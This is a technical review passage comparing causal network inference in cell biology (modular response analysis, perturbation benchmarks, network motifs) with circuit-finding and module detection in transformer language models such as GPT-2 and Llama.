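A Bayesian network is a directed graph without loops in which the probability of each part's value depends only on its parents, the parts with arrows pointing to it. Researchers search for the graph that best explains their data, but observations alone often leave several candidates. For example, the chains A→B→C and C→B→A both imply that A and C are correlated but that the correlation disappears among cells with the same level of B. An experimenter can tell them apart by changing B, which affects only C in the first chain and only A in the second.

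In 2005, Sachs and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network to measurements of 11 signalling molecules in individual human immune cells. They had treated some of the cells with chemicals that activate or inhibit a particular molecule. *Voting-based integration algorithm improves causal network learning from interventional and observational data* reanalyses a small part of these data. The method detected more of the published connections from one observational experiment and one in which a drug inhibited the protein AKT than from two observational experiments. Both analyses used the same number of samples, so the intervention itself helped. But pooling observational and interventional data also created false connections. The study reduced their number by analysing each experiment separately and then combining the results.

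### Calculating direct effects from total effects

Modular response analysis, which Kholodenko and colleagues introduced in 2002, calculates the direct effects that would produce a given set of total effects. *Mapping connections in signaling networks with ambiguous modularity* explains that this is necessary because the effects of perturbing a part soon spread from its immediate targets through the whole network and mask the direct connections.

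Let W(i, j) be the direct effect of part i on part j, which is how much j changes when i rises by one unit and everything else stays fixed. The experimenter pushes the parts by amounts u and waits for the system to settle. The final change in each part is the push it received plus whatever the other parts passed on to it:

x = u + xW.

Subtracting xW from both sides gives x(I − W) = u, where I is the identity matrix, which has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Therefore

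x = uT, where T = (I − W)⁻¹.

T is the matrix of total effects. Rearranging its definition gives the direct effects:

W = I − T⁻¹.

In the system above, the direct effects are 2 from A to B, 3 from B to C and −1 from A to C. The total effect of A on C is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. The table gives the effects of each part on A, B and C, in that order.

| Part pushed | Total effects, T | Inverse, T⁻¹ | Direct effects, W |
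|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 5 | 1, −2, 1 | 0, 2, −1 |
| B | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 1, −3 | 0, 0, 3 |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

A biologist who mistook the total effects for direct connections would infer a strong activating connection from A to C, when the direct connection is inhibitory.

Biologists rarely know how strongly a knockdown pushes a gene, but they can infer the direct connections without knowing this. If the push on A was −0.5 instead of 1, the first row of measurements would be −0.5, −1 and −2.5. Inverting the matrix of raw measurements and dividing each column by its diagonal entry gives I − W for pushes of any size, provided each push acts directly on only one part. The same steps would convert a neural network's response matrix into direct effects if the network were linear.

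Biologists usually work with relative changes. *A Hidden Feedback in Signaling Cascades Is Revealed* explains that a coefficient of 0.5 then means that a 10 per cent rise in one part causes a 5 per cent rise in the other.

According to *Modular response analysis reformulated as a multilinear regression problem*, the method requires the experimenter to perturb every part, let the system reach a steady state each time, and assume that responses are roughly linear. Responses are more likely to be linear when perturbations are small, so a complete knockout may be too drastic.

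*Inference of a three-gene network underpinning epidermal stem cell development* applies the method to a real network of three genes in the worm *C. elegans*, including *egl-18* from the vulva example. Counts of RNA molecules conflicted with the published wiring diagram, but the counts were noisy and changed as the worms developed. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data at different stages of development, which showed how much each inferred arrow depended on the particular cells they had measured.

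### Hidden parts, noise and feedback

If nobody measures B, the calculation counts A's effect through B as direct and gives 5, although A's actual direct effect on C is negative. This problem is common in screens that measure only RNA, because many steps between genes involve proteins. An unmeasured common cause is less of a problem. If D drives both A and C, a regression may wrongly connect them, but perturbing A does not change D, so it creates no false effect on C.

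Noise is a more serious problem, because the calculation often subtracts one large number from another. In the example, the direct effect of A on C is 5 − 2 × 3 = −1. If the experimenter measures the total effect as 4.5, which is 10 per cent too low, the calculated direct effect is −1.5, which is off by 50 per cent. If they measure it as 6, the calculated direct effect is zero and the arrow disappears. Real errors can be much larger. *Identifying biological perturbation targets through causal differential networks* (Wu, Padia and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of two experiments by the same laboratory on the same cell line, in which the changes in gene expression for the same perturbation had a median correlation of only 0.16. The problem is worse when perturbations have nearly identical response profiles, such as damage to different parts of the mitochondria, because the inverse then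 greatly magnifies small errors.

The equation still holds when there is feedback. Suppose C also acts on A, with a direct effect of −0.2. Pushing A by one unit now raises A by only 0.5, B by 1 and C by 2.5, because the rise in C pushes A back down. Every part affects every other, so all nine total effects are nonzero, but inverting their matrix still recovers exactly four arrows. However, the experimenter has to wait for the system to settle, and a cell may die or change type before then. Most Bayesian networks cannot represent this system, because they don't allow loops.

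### How well network inference works in cells

The DREAM challenges test network inference by giving teams data without the answers. For DREAM5, in 2010, teams submitted ranked lists of arrows for several sets of gene expression data. According to *TIGRESS*, the organisers revealed only afterwards that one dataset was simulated and others came from *E. coli* and yeast. *Data- and knowledge-based modeling of gene regulatory networks* reports that no single method did best in every DREAM challenge. Combining many teams' predictions worked about as well as the best individual entry, even when some of those predictions were poor.

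But the combined predictions were much less accurate for real cells than for simulated ones. *ComHub* pooled the networks from 35 DREAM5 methods and counted how many targets they gave each gene. These counts had a correlation of 0.71 with the correct counts for the simulated network and 0.38 for *E. coli*. Predicting the counts is also easier than finding the arrows between genes, since a method can give a gene the right number of targets and still choose the wrong ones.

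Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2022), in *CausalBench*, took advantage of the much larger Perturb-seq screens by Replogle and colleagues. They used 622 perturbed genes in K562 cells and 383 in RPE1 cells. Nobody knows the true wiring of these cells, so Chevalley and colleagues kept back a fifth of the data and used it to calculate two scores:

- The mean Wasserstein distance measures how far the target of each predicted arrow shifts when the experimenter perturbs the gene at the other end. If every cell's expression of the target rises by 2, the distance is 2. Higher scores are better.
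- The false omission rate covers pairs of genes with no predicted route from the first to the second. It is the share of these pairs in which perturbing the first gene detectably changes the second. Lower scores are better, but even a perfect graph would score about 5 per cent, because the statistical test has that rate of false alarms.

Methods that used interventions did no better than methods that used only observations. The fairest comparison was between GES, which searches for the best graph from observations, and GIES, which extends GES to also use interventions. GIES did no better than GES in either cell line, which contradicted theory and earlier results on simulated data. One likely reason is that Chevalley and colleagues had to divide the genes into small groups, because many of the methods could not handle hundreds at once, and so the data for each group left out regulators in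 other groups.

They then organised a competition for methods that would make better use of interventions. Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues (2023), in *The CausalBench challenge*, report these scores for K562 cells:

| Method | Uses interventions | Mean Wasserstein distance | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Difference, top 1,000 arrows | Yes | 0.590 | 0.170 |
| Mean Difference, top 5,000 arrows | Yes | 0.442 | 0.143 |
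| SparseRC | Yes | 0.357 | 0.165 |
| DCDI-G | Yes | 0.183 | 0.182 |
| GIES | Yes | 0.155 | 0.183 |
| GRNBoost, a relative of GENIE3 | No | 0.133 | 0.126 |

Mean Difference calculates how much each gene's average expression changes after each perturbation and draws arrows for the largest changes, so it is hardly a method of network inference. In the three-part example, it would rank A→C first, with a change of 5, although the direct effect is −1. This mistake would improve the first score, which also measures total effects, and would not worsen the second, which examines only missing routes. Chevalley and colleagues acknowledge that the scores cannot separate direct effects from indirect ones. The competition therefore showed that interventions help to predict which genes respond to which, but not that anyone had recovered the direct connections.

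SparseRC does try to separate them, by fitting x = u + xW and assuming that u is nonzero for only a few genes in any one cell. It did better than the older causal methods. When the organisers supplied only a quarter of the interventions, it came second for K562 cells and joint second for RPE1 cells. Comparing averages is little help for a gene that nobody has perturbed, but a model of the whole network can still use that gene's ordinary variation.

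*A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the benchmark, also compared the predictions with databases of known interactions. Mean Difference did well again, but SparseRC did not. Some of these databases include indirect links, so this test does not show which method is best at finding direct ones.

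Simulations can settle that, because the researcher chooses the connections. Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, first simulated networks of ten genes without measurement noise. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on how many of its arrows were right and, with less weight, how many of the true arrows it found. Two causal methods, AVICI and DCDI, scored 0.92 and 0.90. Mean Difference scored 0.80, and GRNBoost2, which ignores interventions, scored 0.53. As the three-part example would suggest, Mean Difference added arrows for indirect effects and GRNBoost2 drew many arrows backwards.

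The advantage of the causal methods disappeared in more realistic conditions. In simulated networks of 40 genes with the noise typical of single-cell data, Mean Difference did best. It also generally scored highest on real data from melanoma cells, where several of the causal methods did little better than chance. With all 221 usable genes, no two methods shared more than 4.8 per cent of their arrows, so most of the networks must be largely wrong, though the low overlap doesn't show which.

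Methods that allow feedback have not solved the problem either. *Interpretable Neural ODEs for Gene Regulatory Network Discovery under Perturbations* describes one such method, but GENIE3 and DCDI did marginally better than it on simulated networks of 100 genes without loops.

Some researchers hope to use predictions from deep learning models in place of missing experiments, but the evidence is mixed. Alwani and Wang, in *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, fed predictions from four such models, including Geneformer, into four causal discovery methods and found that they made the methods worse at recovering networks. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* describes a different model, whose predictions filled gaps in real data instead of replacing the data. These predictions lowered the false omission rate, but that score can improve even when direct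 connections are identified no more accurately.

### Finding the connections that matter in a transformer

Because all the components of a transformer share the residual stream, a head in one layer has a direct connection to every head in later layers. Researchers can calculate from the weights how strongly one head's output could affect another head, but the actual effect depends on the input.

Wang and colleagues found the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Small with path patching, which changes what one component receives from another and leaves the rest of the input alone. Let r be the normal input to component C, a(x) the output of head A on a normal sentence, and a(x′) its output on an altered one. The experimenter gives C the input

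r − a(x) + a(x′)

and measures how the resulting change in C affects the readout. Every other component still receives A's normal output. In the three-part example, raising A by one unit in C's input alone lowers C by 1, so the experiment gives the direct effect without any matrix inversion. The result is exact for that pair of sentences, though another altered sentence might give a different answer.

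The drawback is the number of connections. GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one could feed the other. In each pair, the earlier head can affect the later one in three ways, by changing its queries, its keys or its values.

Automated circuit discovery (ACDC), which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, starts with the whole network and tests each connection in turn, working backwards from the output. It replaces the connection's signal with the one produced by an altered input and measures how much the model's output probabilities change. If they change by less than a chosen threshold, it permanently removes the connection before testing the next. The remaining connections form the circuit.

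This procedure is greedy, so its result can depend on the order of the tests. If two connections form an OR pair, the first one tested looks unnecessary because the second compensates. Once the first is gone, the second looks essential. ACDC would then keep only the second, and its output would not show that the first could have worked equally well.

Edge attribution patching replaces the separate tests with the same kind of gradient estimate as attribution patching, applied to connections instead of components:

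effect of changing A's signal to C ≈ [a(x′) − a(x)] · slope of the readout with respect to C's input.

One gradient is enough to estimate the effect of every connection, but the estimate is again accurate only for small changes, and the error can be very large in attention heads. Suppose a head splits its attention between two names, with 99 per cent on one of them, and a patch lowers that name's score by 10. Its share would fall to about 0.4 per cent. The slope at the starting point predicts a fall of only about 10 percentage points, because small changes in the score have little effect when the share is close to 100 per cent. Integrated gradients, a more accurate variant, averages the slope at several points between the two activations but needs a separate gradient for each point.

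Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues described in 2025, are based on a simpler model built for a single prompt. This model replaces the MLP layers with a dictionary of features trained to reproduce the layers' outputs, and it fixes the attention weights and normalisation at their values on the prompt. The direct effect of one feature on another is then linear and equals the first feature's activation times a fixed number. Because the direct effects are known, a researcher can use T = (I − W)⁻¹ in the forward direction to add up the effects along all routes from a feature to the output.

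The simplification has two drawbacks. The dictionary never reproduces the MLP layers perfectly, so the graph includes error terms that nobody can interpret. And because the attention weights are frozen, the graph can show what a head moved from one word to another, but not why the head attended to the first word. In the indirect object circuit, the graph would miss the main contribution of the S-inhibition heads, which is to redirect the attention of the name movers.

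### Measuring whether a circuit is faithful

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided the dictionary by applying a similar simplification to the model's own neurons. They froze the normalisation, the attention weights and part of each neuron's nonlinear function, then computed a single gradient through the resulting model. They used the gradient only to choose the neurons, and tested the choice by intervening on the original model.

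The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns to find a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, and 40 new pairs to test it. Their main score was

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(model) − m(nothing)].

The metric m is the logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms. To compute m(circuit), everything outside the circuit is set to its average activation, and to compute m(nothing), the whole model is set to average activations. If the intact model scores 4, the fully ablated model 0 and the circuit 3.6, faithfulness is 0.9. A second score, completeness, uses the same formula with the circuit ablated and the rest left intact. Its ideal value is 0, because nothing outside the circuit should be able to do the task.

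Circuits of about 200 MLP neurons, out of more than 450,000 in Llama 3.1 8B, came close to the ideal on both scores. Earlier researchers had concluded that neuron circuits were far larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues trace much of this difference to those researchers' choice to count the values an MLP layer adds to the residual stream as neurons. Using the activations inside the layer instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and the better attribution method closed the remaining gap.

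The 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism, because the count leaves out attention heads, and only attention can carry information from the subject to a later position. The scores also test which neurons matter but not the arrows between them, so two diagrams that differ only in their arrows would score the same. Even if a circuit is faithful, other circuits might also pass the test.

A second experiment gives better evidence about the connections. The model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, which requires identifying the state first. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons that represent this intermediate step, and changed the model's answer by altering their activations. Later parts of the model must therefore use what these neurons compute. Researchers had previously found an analogous step with attribution graphs, which use dictionary features,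 so the result does not seem to depend on whether one analyzes neurons or features.

Faithfulness also depends on the replacement value. Arora and colleagues' figures come from mean ablation on short, regular sentences, so they are not directly comparable with scores from other tests.

### Reading wiring from attention

Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene expression, treats genes as tokens. Its attention weights therefore link pairs of genes, and some researchers have used such weights to estimate gene regulation. In *Molecular causality in the advent of foundation models*, Lobentanzer, Rodriguez-Mier and colleagues (2024) note that some of Geneformer's layers attend mainly to highly expressed or highly connected genes, while others are hard to interpret.

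*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* tested these links against the Replogle screens. For each knockdown, it ranked the other genes by their attention link to the perturbed gene and checked whether the genes that responded ranked near the top. A ranking scores 0.5 if it is no better than chance and 1 if it is perfect.

| Basis for the ranking | K562 cells | RPE1 cells |
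|---|---|---|
| Attention link with the perturbed gene | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation with the perturbed gene | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| How much the gene's expression normally varies | 0.881 | 0.866 |

The last ranking was by far the most accurate, even though it is the same whichever gene the experimenters perturbed and so contains no information about connections between genes. It was accurate because some genes respond to many perturbations. In K562 cells, a predictor that used only such properties of individual genes scored 0.895, and adding the attention links lowered the score by 0.0004.

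The study also compared the links with a database of known regulatory connections. Attention agreed with the database better than chance, but about 76 per cent of this advantage disappeared once the analysis controlled for each gene's expression level and variability. Correlation lost only about 9 per cent of its advantage. The claim that attention captures only co-expression is a little too strong, since attention clearly did better than correlation in RPE1 cells. But attention did worse than correlation in an experiment that raised gene activity instead of lowering it.

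The ablations seem to support the same conclusion, but the result may depend on which layer the score was computed from. Removing the 50 heads whose attention best matched known regulation lowered the score only from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not statistically significant, while removing 20 random heads lowered it significantly, to 0.697. The intact model's score is the same as the score for attention in layer 13. If the ablation tests also used attention from that layer, removing heads in later layers could not have affected the score, which would explain why it stayed at exactly 0.704 when every head in layer 14 was removed. The attention patterns that best match known regulation are mostly in late layers, whereas the random heads come from the whole model, so the difference between the two ablations may be due more to the heads' location than to their function.

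The attention links performed poorly against single-gene baselines. This result does not depend on the ablations, and it is enough reason not to treat attention as a map of gene regulation. Attention is also an unreliable map of the model's own internal connections, because an attention weight shows how much a head reads from a position, but not what it copies from there or whether any later component uses it. A researcher can test a link by blocking it and measuring the change in the model's prediction for the target gene. A large change would show that the model relies on the link, but only an experiment on cells could show that the link also exists in the cell.

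## Recurring wiring patterns and modules

Even a correct wiring diagram can be too large to understand, so biologists look for small patterns that recur throughout a network and for larger groups of parts that connect mainly to each other. Wentworth came to believe that people can understand systems nobody designed in large part because of such patterns.

### Network motifs

A network motif is a small wiring pattern that occurs much more often in a network than in randomized versions of it. Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues introduced the idea in *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli* (2002). Their network had 577 arrows from 116 transcription factors to 424 operons, which are groups of neighbouring genes that the cell transcribes together.

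They counted the patterns formed by three or four connected operons, then counted the same patterns in 1,000 randomized networks. One way to randomize a network is to pick two arrows, X₁→Y₁ and X₂→Y₂, swap their ends to get X₁→Y₂ and X₂→Y₁, and repeat this many times. Every operon keeps its number of incoming and outgoing arrows, so a pattern cannot stand out merely because a few transcription factors regulate many genes. The usual score is

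Z = (count in the real network − average count in randomized networks) / standard deviation of the randomized counts.

The feed-forward loop, in which X regulates Y and both regulate Z, was the only three-operon pattern that was significantly more common than in randomized networks. A loop is coherent if X's direct effect on Z has the same sign as its effect through Y. *E. coli* had 34 coherent loops, compared with 4.4 ± 3 (mean ± standard deviation) in the randomized networks, which gives a z-score of about 9.9. It had six incoherent loops, compared with 2.5 ± 2, for a z-score of 1.75.

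### A filter against brief signals

Shen-Orr and colleagues used a simple model to suggest what the coherent loop might do. Suppose that X activates Y, and that the cell makes Z only while X is on and Y is above half its maximum level. With time measured in protein lifetimes, the equations are

dY/dt = [1 if X is on, otherwise 0] − Y

dZ/dt = [1 if X is on and Y > 0.5, otherwise 0] − Z.

After X switches on, Y rises as 1 − e⁻ᵗ and reaches 0.5 after 0.69 lifetimes. If X stays on for only 0.5 lifetimes, Y peaks at 0.39 and the cell makes no Z. If X stays on for 2 lifetimes, Z starts to rise after 0.69 lifetimes and reaches a level of 0.73. Production of Z stops as soon as X switches off.

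A simple chain, X→Y→Z, would also ignore the brief signal, but after the longer one it would keep making Z for another 0.55 lifetimes, until Y fell below the threshold. The direct arrow from X to Z therefore makes the shutdown faster. Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon, in *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*, called this behaviour sign-sensitive because the loop delays switching on but not switching off. In *E. coli*, such a loop controls the genes for digesting the sugar arabinose, and the cell expresses these genes when arabinose is present and glucose is absent. *Systems Modeling at Multiple Levels of Regulation* notes that studies in *E. coli* have confirmed the delay.

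### What a motif count can establish

A pattern can be common for reasons unrelated to what it does. Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (2004), in *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, connected 900 nodes on a grid at random, with nearby nodes more likely to connect. This network had more feed-forward loops, and more of two other patterns, than randomized networks did. Earlier researchers had found an excess of the same three patterns among the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and had suggested that evolution favoured them. Worm neurons also connect mostly to their neighbours, which could explain the excess, because randomizing the network by swapping arrows removes that tendency along with the motifs.

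Artzy-Randrup and colleagues also grew networks by adding nodes that were more likely to connect to well-connected ones. They set the arrows' directions by two rules, neither of which selected for or against feed-forward loops. The loops were unusually common when arrows ran from older nodes to newer ones, and unusually rare when the directions were random.

Another difficulty is that patterns overlap. In a bi-fan, two regulators both act on the same two targets. Two regulators that share 20 targets form 190 bi-fans, so duplicating one regulator's gene could create all of them at once. *Evolutionary Models for Formation of Network Motifs and Modularity* reports that in yeast, 442 pairs of regulators with unusually many shared targets account for 68 per cent of all bi-fans, about 280 per pair. Fodor, Brand and colleagues (2020) showed in *Intrinsic limitations in mainstream methods of identifying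 network motifs in biology* that the standard tests can misjudge significance because they treat motifs as independent.

The feed-forward loop is still over-represented under a more careful test. Stivala and Lomi (2021), in *Testing biological network motif significance with exponential random graph models*, fitted a statistical model that estimates the tendency towards several patterns at once. Loops count as over-represented only if there are more of them than hubs, two-step chains and the other patterns in the model would produce. The coefficient for loops was 2.89 in *E. coli* (95 per cent confidence interval 0.80 to 4.97) and 2.30 in yeast (0.48 to 4.11). This is good evidence that the excess is real, though it does not show that natural selection caused it.

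Even when a pattern really is more common than expected by chance, we can't infer from this what it does. Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs*, simulated five versions of the bi-fan, based on examples from yeast, and gave them all the same rate constants. One version passed its two inputs through to its two outputs, another acted as an AND gate, and a third acted as an OR gate. The AND and OR versions had the same arrows with the same signs, and differed only in whether a gene needed both regulators or just one.

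The feed-forward loop has the same ambiguity. If either X or Y is enough to activate Z, the brief signal in the example switches Z on immediately. After the longer signal ends, the cell keeps making Z for 0.55 lifetimes, so the loop now filters out brief interruptions instead of brief signals. *Nonlinear delay differential equations and their application to modeling biological network motifs* attributes the loop's main behaviours to the difference in delay between its two routes and to the logic at Z, neither of which appears in an ordinary wiring diagram.

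Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, defend a weaker link between structure and function. They examined all 104 three-node motifs and argue that wiring determines general properties of a motif's dynamics, such as the variety of repeating cycles it can settle into. Wiring can therefore limit what a motif can do without determining what it does in a particular cell.

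A network may also work well without any meaningful motifs. Frank (2025), in *Circuit design in biology and machine learning*, wired 20 nodes together at random and trained only a regression on their values. The regression predicted a fluctuating signal two time units ahead. Frank notes that the connections between individual nodes in such a network can be almost uncorrelated with what the whole network does.

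### Looking for motifs in neural networks

In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, Olah gives two examples of recurring wiring patterns in vision models. One is the equivariance motif, in which several neurons detect the same shape at different angles and their connections are rotated copies of each other. Suppose eight such neurons feed eight others in the next layer. There are 64 connections between them, but if the strength of each depends only on the difference between the two neurons' angles, eight numbers describe them all. Olah says this motif can simplify circuits in the early layers by a factor of as much as 50.

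The other example is a circuit that recognises dog heads facing left or right. It resembles the toggle switch in gene networks, where two genes repress each other and each activates itself. A cell can use this switch to stay in one state long after a signal has gone. In the vision model, the pattern is spread over successive layers, each standing for a later moment in time. An image passes through these layers only once, so the circuit can sharpen the contrast between left and right but cannot hold a lasting state.

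Researchers identified Olah's motifs by recognising patterns in the weights. Biologists' classic methods for counting motifs, as Olah points out, assume sparse graphs. These methods compare the real network with versions made by swapping the ends of pairs of connections. In a fully connected layer, every possible connection already exists, so swapping produces the same network. To use these methods, researchers would first have to discard weak connections, and the result may depend on which ones they discard.

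*Motif distribution and function of sparse deep neural networks* (2024) studies 350 networks that controlled the flight of a simulated insect and had been pruned of most of their connections. Simple chains were rarer than in equivalent random networks, and all the other motifs were more common. Both differences grew as pruning continued. The result was consistent across many networks, but the pruning rule may have produced some of the pattern, since it determines which connections remain. *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adds a helpful baseline by comparing the same network's motif Z-scores before and after training.

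Researchers could count motifs in a circuit that an attribution method has extracted from a language model, but the count would partly reflect the method used. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that two such methods produced very different circuits for the same task. Of the components in either circuit, only 23 per cent were in both, and the figure for neurons was 16 per cent. Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 56 per cent.

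Feed-forward loops are unavoidable in a transformer because the residual stream gives every head both direct and indirect routes to later layers. Their abundance reflects the architecture, so it is weak evidence about the effects of training. They also cannot filter out brief signals within a single run on fixed text, because each component computes its output only once at each position.

### Communities of attention heads

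Modules are larger groups of parts with more connections among themselves than to the rest of the network. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* looks for them in its map of connections between attention heads. It measures how closely the directions that one head writes to in the residual stream match those that a later head reads from:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖).

W is the earlier head's writing matrix, R is the later head's reading matrix, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is 0 if the later head reads from none of the directions the earlier head writes to, and it can be at most 1. If the heads had random orientations, C² would average 1/768 in GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions.

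As with motifs, the results depend on the baseline. In GPT-2 Small, 47 per cent of the possible connections would count as unusually strong if they were compared with random orientations. The map therefore includes only connections that are unusually strong compared with others of the same type that span the same number of layers, after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple comparisons. This leaves 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections, with those that affect a head's queries, keys and values counted separately.

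An algorithm called Louvain then groups the heads so as to maximise the modularity,

Q = share of connections inside groups − share expected by chance,

where the chance share takes into account how many connections each head has. It found five communities of between 19 and 38 heads, each spanning at least eight of the 12 layers, with Q = 0.283. Repeating the search from ten random starting points gave broadly similar groups.

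That score alone is not evidence of modules, because an algorithm that maximises Q will find some modularity even in a random graph. The Q it finds in a random graph is roughly 0.97 × √((1 − p)/(np)), where n is the number of nodes and p is the share of possible links that exist. For the 133 heads and 717 linked pairs in this graph, the formula gives 0.28.

One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's main induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Five heads chosen at random would all fall in the same community only about once in 440 attempts. The community of 30 heads also contained two of the three primary name movers, heads 9.6 and 9.9.

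### Ablating a community

The study tested whether this community matters for copying by giving models a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. It measured copying by how much lower the loss was on the repeat than on the first block. In GPT-2 Small, mean ablation of the whole community removed 94.7 per cent of this advantage. Ablating random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the community typically removed 1.9 per cent.

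Some of that damage was inevitable, because the study chose this community for its five induction heads, and ablating those alone removed 60.8 per cent. But ablating the other 25 heads and leaving the induction heads intact removed 72.9 per cent. These 25 include head 4.11, a previous token head that supplies the induction heads with information. Ablating 4.11 alone removed just 1.9 per cent, and ablating the remaining 24 removed 13.5 per cent, so the interaction is 72.9 − 1.9 − 13.5 = 57.5 percentage points. The 24 probably include heads that can take over from 4.11 when it is ablated. Ablating the 24 alone was not clearly more damaging than ablating arbitrary heads, since one of the five matched random sets removed 36.1 per cent.

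The study repeated the experiment in five more models. The table gives the percentage of the copying advantage that each ablation removed. The percentage can exceed 100 if the model does worse on the repeat than on the first block.

| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Rest of community | Whole community | Random heads, matched by layer | Random heads from outside the community |
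|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 30 of 144 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 184 of 720 | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |

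The clearest result comes from GPT-2 Medium. Ablating only its five main induction heads had little effect, as did ablating random heads, but the community of 47 heads was almost indispensable. An experimenter who ablated only the most obvious heads would therefore have missed what the module search found.

The controls are weaker in Pythia-2.8B, the largest model, because its community contains more than half the heads in 17 layers. That left too few other heads to build a separate control with the same number in each layer. The layer-matched sets had to include 222 heads from the community, which may explain why they removed 90.5 per cent of the advantage. Random sets of 443 heads drawn entirely from the other 581 removed only 2.9 per cent, so copying seems to depend on heads inside the community. But a community with 43 per cent of the model's heads barely narrows down where the mechanism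 is. In GPT-Neo, even random heads from outside the community removed most of the advantage, so that experiment is not evidence for a module.

The study ablated only one of the five communities in GPT-2 Small, the one whose function could be guessed in advance. Nobody yet knows whether the other four have distinctive functions.

### Does unusual structure predict importance?

*Structure is not mechanism*, which also reported the rescue and pair experiments on weight rows, tested more directly whether structure reveals importance. In each of 22 text and DNA models, it selected one row of MLP weights with unusually large output for its layer. It chose all the rows before ablating anything, then compared each with five random rows from the same layer.

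In 20 of the 22 models, ablating the candidate raised the loss by more than the median for the random control rows. The effects ranged from a 0.79 per cent fall in loss to a 699 per cent rise, and the median gap between candidate and control was only 0.88 percentage points. The random rows had much smaller weights, so the study also compared each candidate with the five rows in its layer that had the largest weights by its measure. Ablating the candidate raised the loss by more than the median for these rows in 19 models, which suggests that large activations were a better guide to important rows than large weights.

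The study then asked whether a candidate's structure predicted how much damage its loss would do. Each of these rows responds to products of pairs of inputs, and the coefficients of those products form a matrix. Spectral concentration is the share of that matrix's total squared size that lies along its strongest direction:

q₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …),

where the σs are the matrix's singular values, from largest to smallest. A row with q₁ near 1 responds to essentially one pattern. The rank correlation between q₁ and the damage was 0.074, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.39 to 0.51. The size of the matrix had a correlation of 0.441 with damage across all the models but −0.042 among the ten text decoders.

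With 22 models, the interval is wide enough to allow a moderate relationship. Every candidate was also already an extreme row, which makes correlations among them harder to detect. The practical conclusion still holds, because two rows with similar structure could have very different effects, and only an ablation revealed which one mattered.

The study avoided the differences between models by ablating 36 rows within one layer of each of two models. The activation ratio, which compares a row's peak activation with that of other rows in the layer, was not a useful predictor of damage below 5, the cutoff for selecting candidates. Above 5, its rank correlation with damage was 0.64 in GENERator and 0.98 in SmolLM2-1.7B, but some rows were still seriously misranked. In SmolLM2, row 749 had the second-highest ratio although ablating it did almost no damage, while ablating row 161, which had the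 fourth-highest, did far more.

### Why modules might arise

Kashtan and Alon used simulated evolution to show one way that modules could arise. Small logic circuits had to compute (X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W), then (X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W), and the goal kept switching between the two. XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is on. Both goals require the same two XOR calculations, and circuits that kept these in separate modules could adapt to each switch by changing only how they combined the results. With a single fixed goal, evolution usually produced circuits that worked but were not modular.

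In *Insights from Systems Biology*, Liu suggests that large language models should be modular for a similar reason, since their varied training data contain many tasks with shared parts. The comparison is imperfect because Kashtan and Alon's circuits had to meet one goal at a time and then adapt to another. A language model usually trains on a mixture of tasks throughout, so it may never benefit from being easy to rewire.

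Another explanation is that long connections are penalised. Liu describes neural networks that became sparser and easier to understand when researchers added such a penalty. Animals face a similar constraint, because long nerve fibres take up space and energy. Ordinary transformer training does not penalise distance, and the residual stream carries a head's output to every later layer without using extra resources. In the map of GPT-2 Small, 6.4 per cent of head pairs one layer apart had a selected connection, compared with 12.5 per cent of those eleven layers apart. Connections were selected by comparing each pair with others at the same distance, so these figures do not show that distant heads have stronger connections on average. But they give no sign that the model uses long connections sparingly.

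Trained models provide evidence that learning creates the structure in the map. In an untrained model, only 2 or 3 per cent of head pairs were much more closely aligned than expected by chance, and about as many were much less aligned. After 1,000 of Pythia-160M's 143,000 training steps, 61 per cent of the connections to keys were unusually strong and none were unusually weak. By the end of training, 27 per cent were unusually weak, which means that many heads had learned to write where particular later heads do not read. Modules would need some separation of this kind, but these figures describe pairs of heads, not communities. To test whether changing goals cause modularity, researchers could train the same architecture on alternating tasks and on a constant mixture of them, then compare each model's modularity with that of randomized graphs.

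## Tests on systems whose mechanism is known

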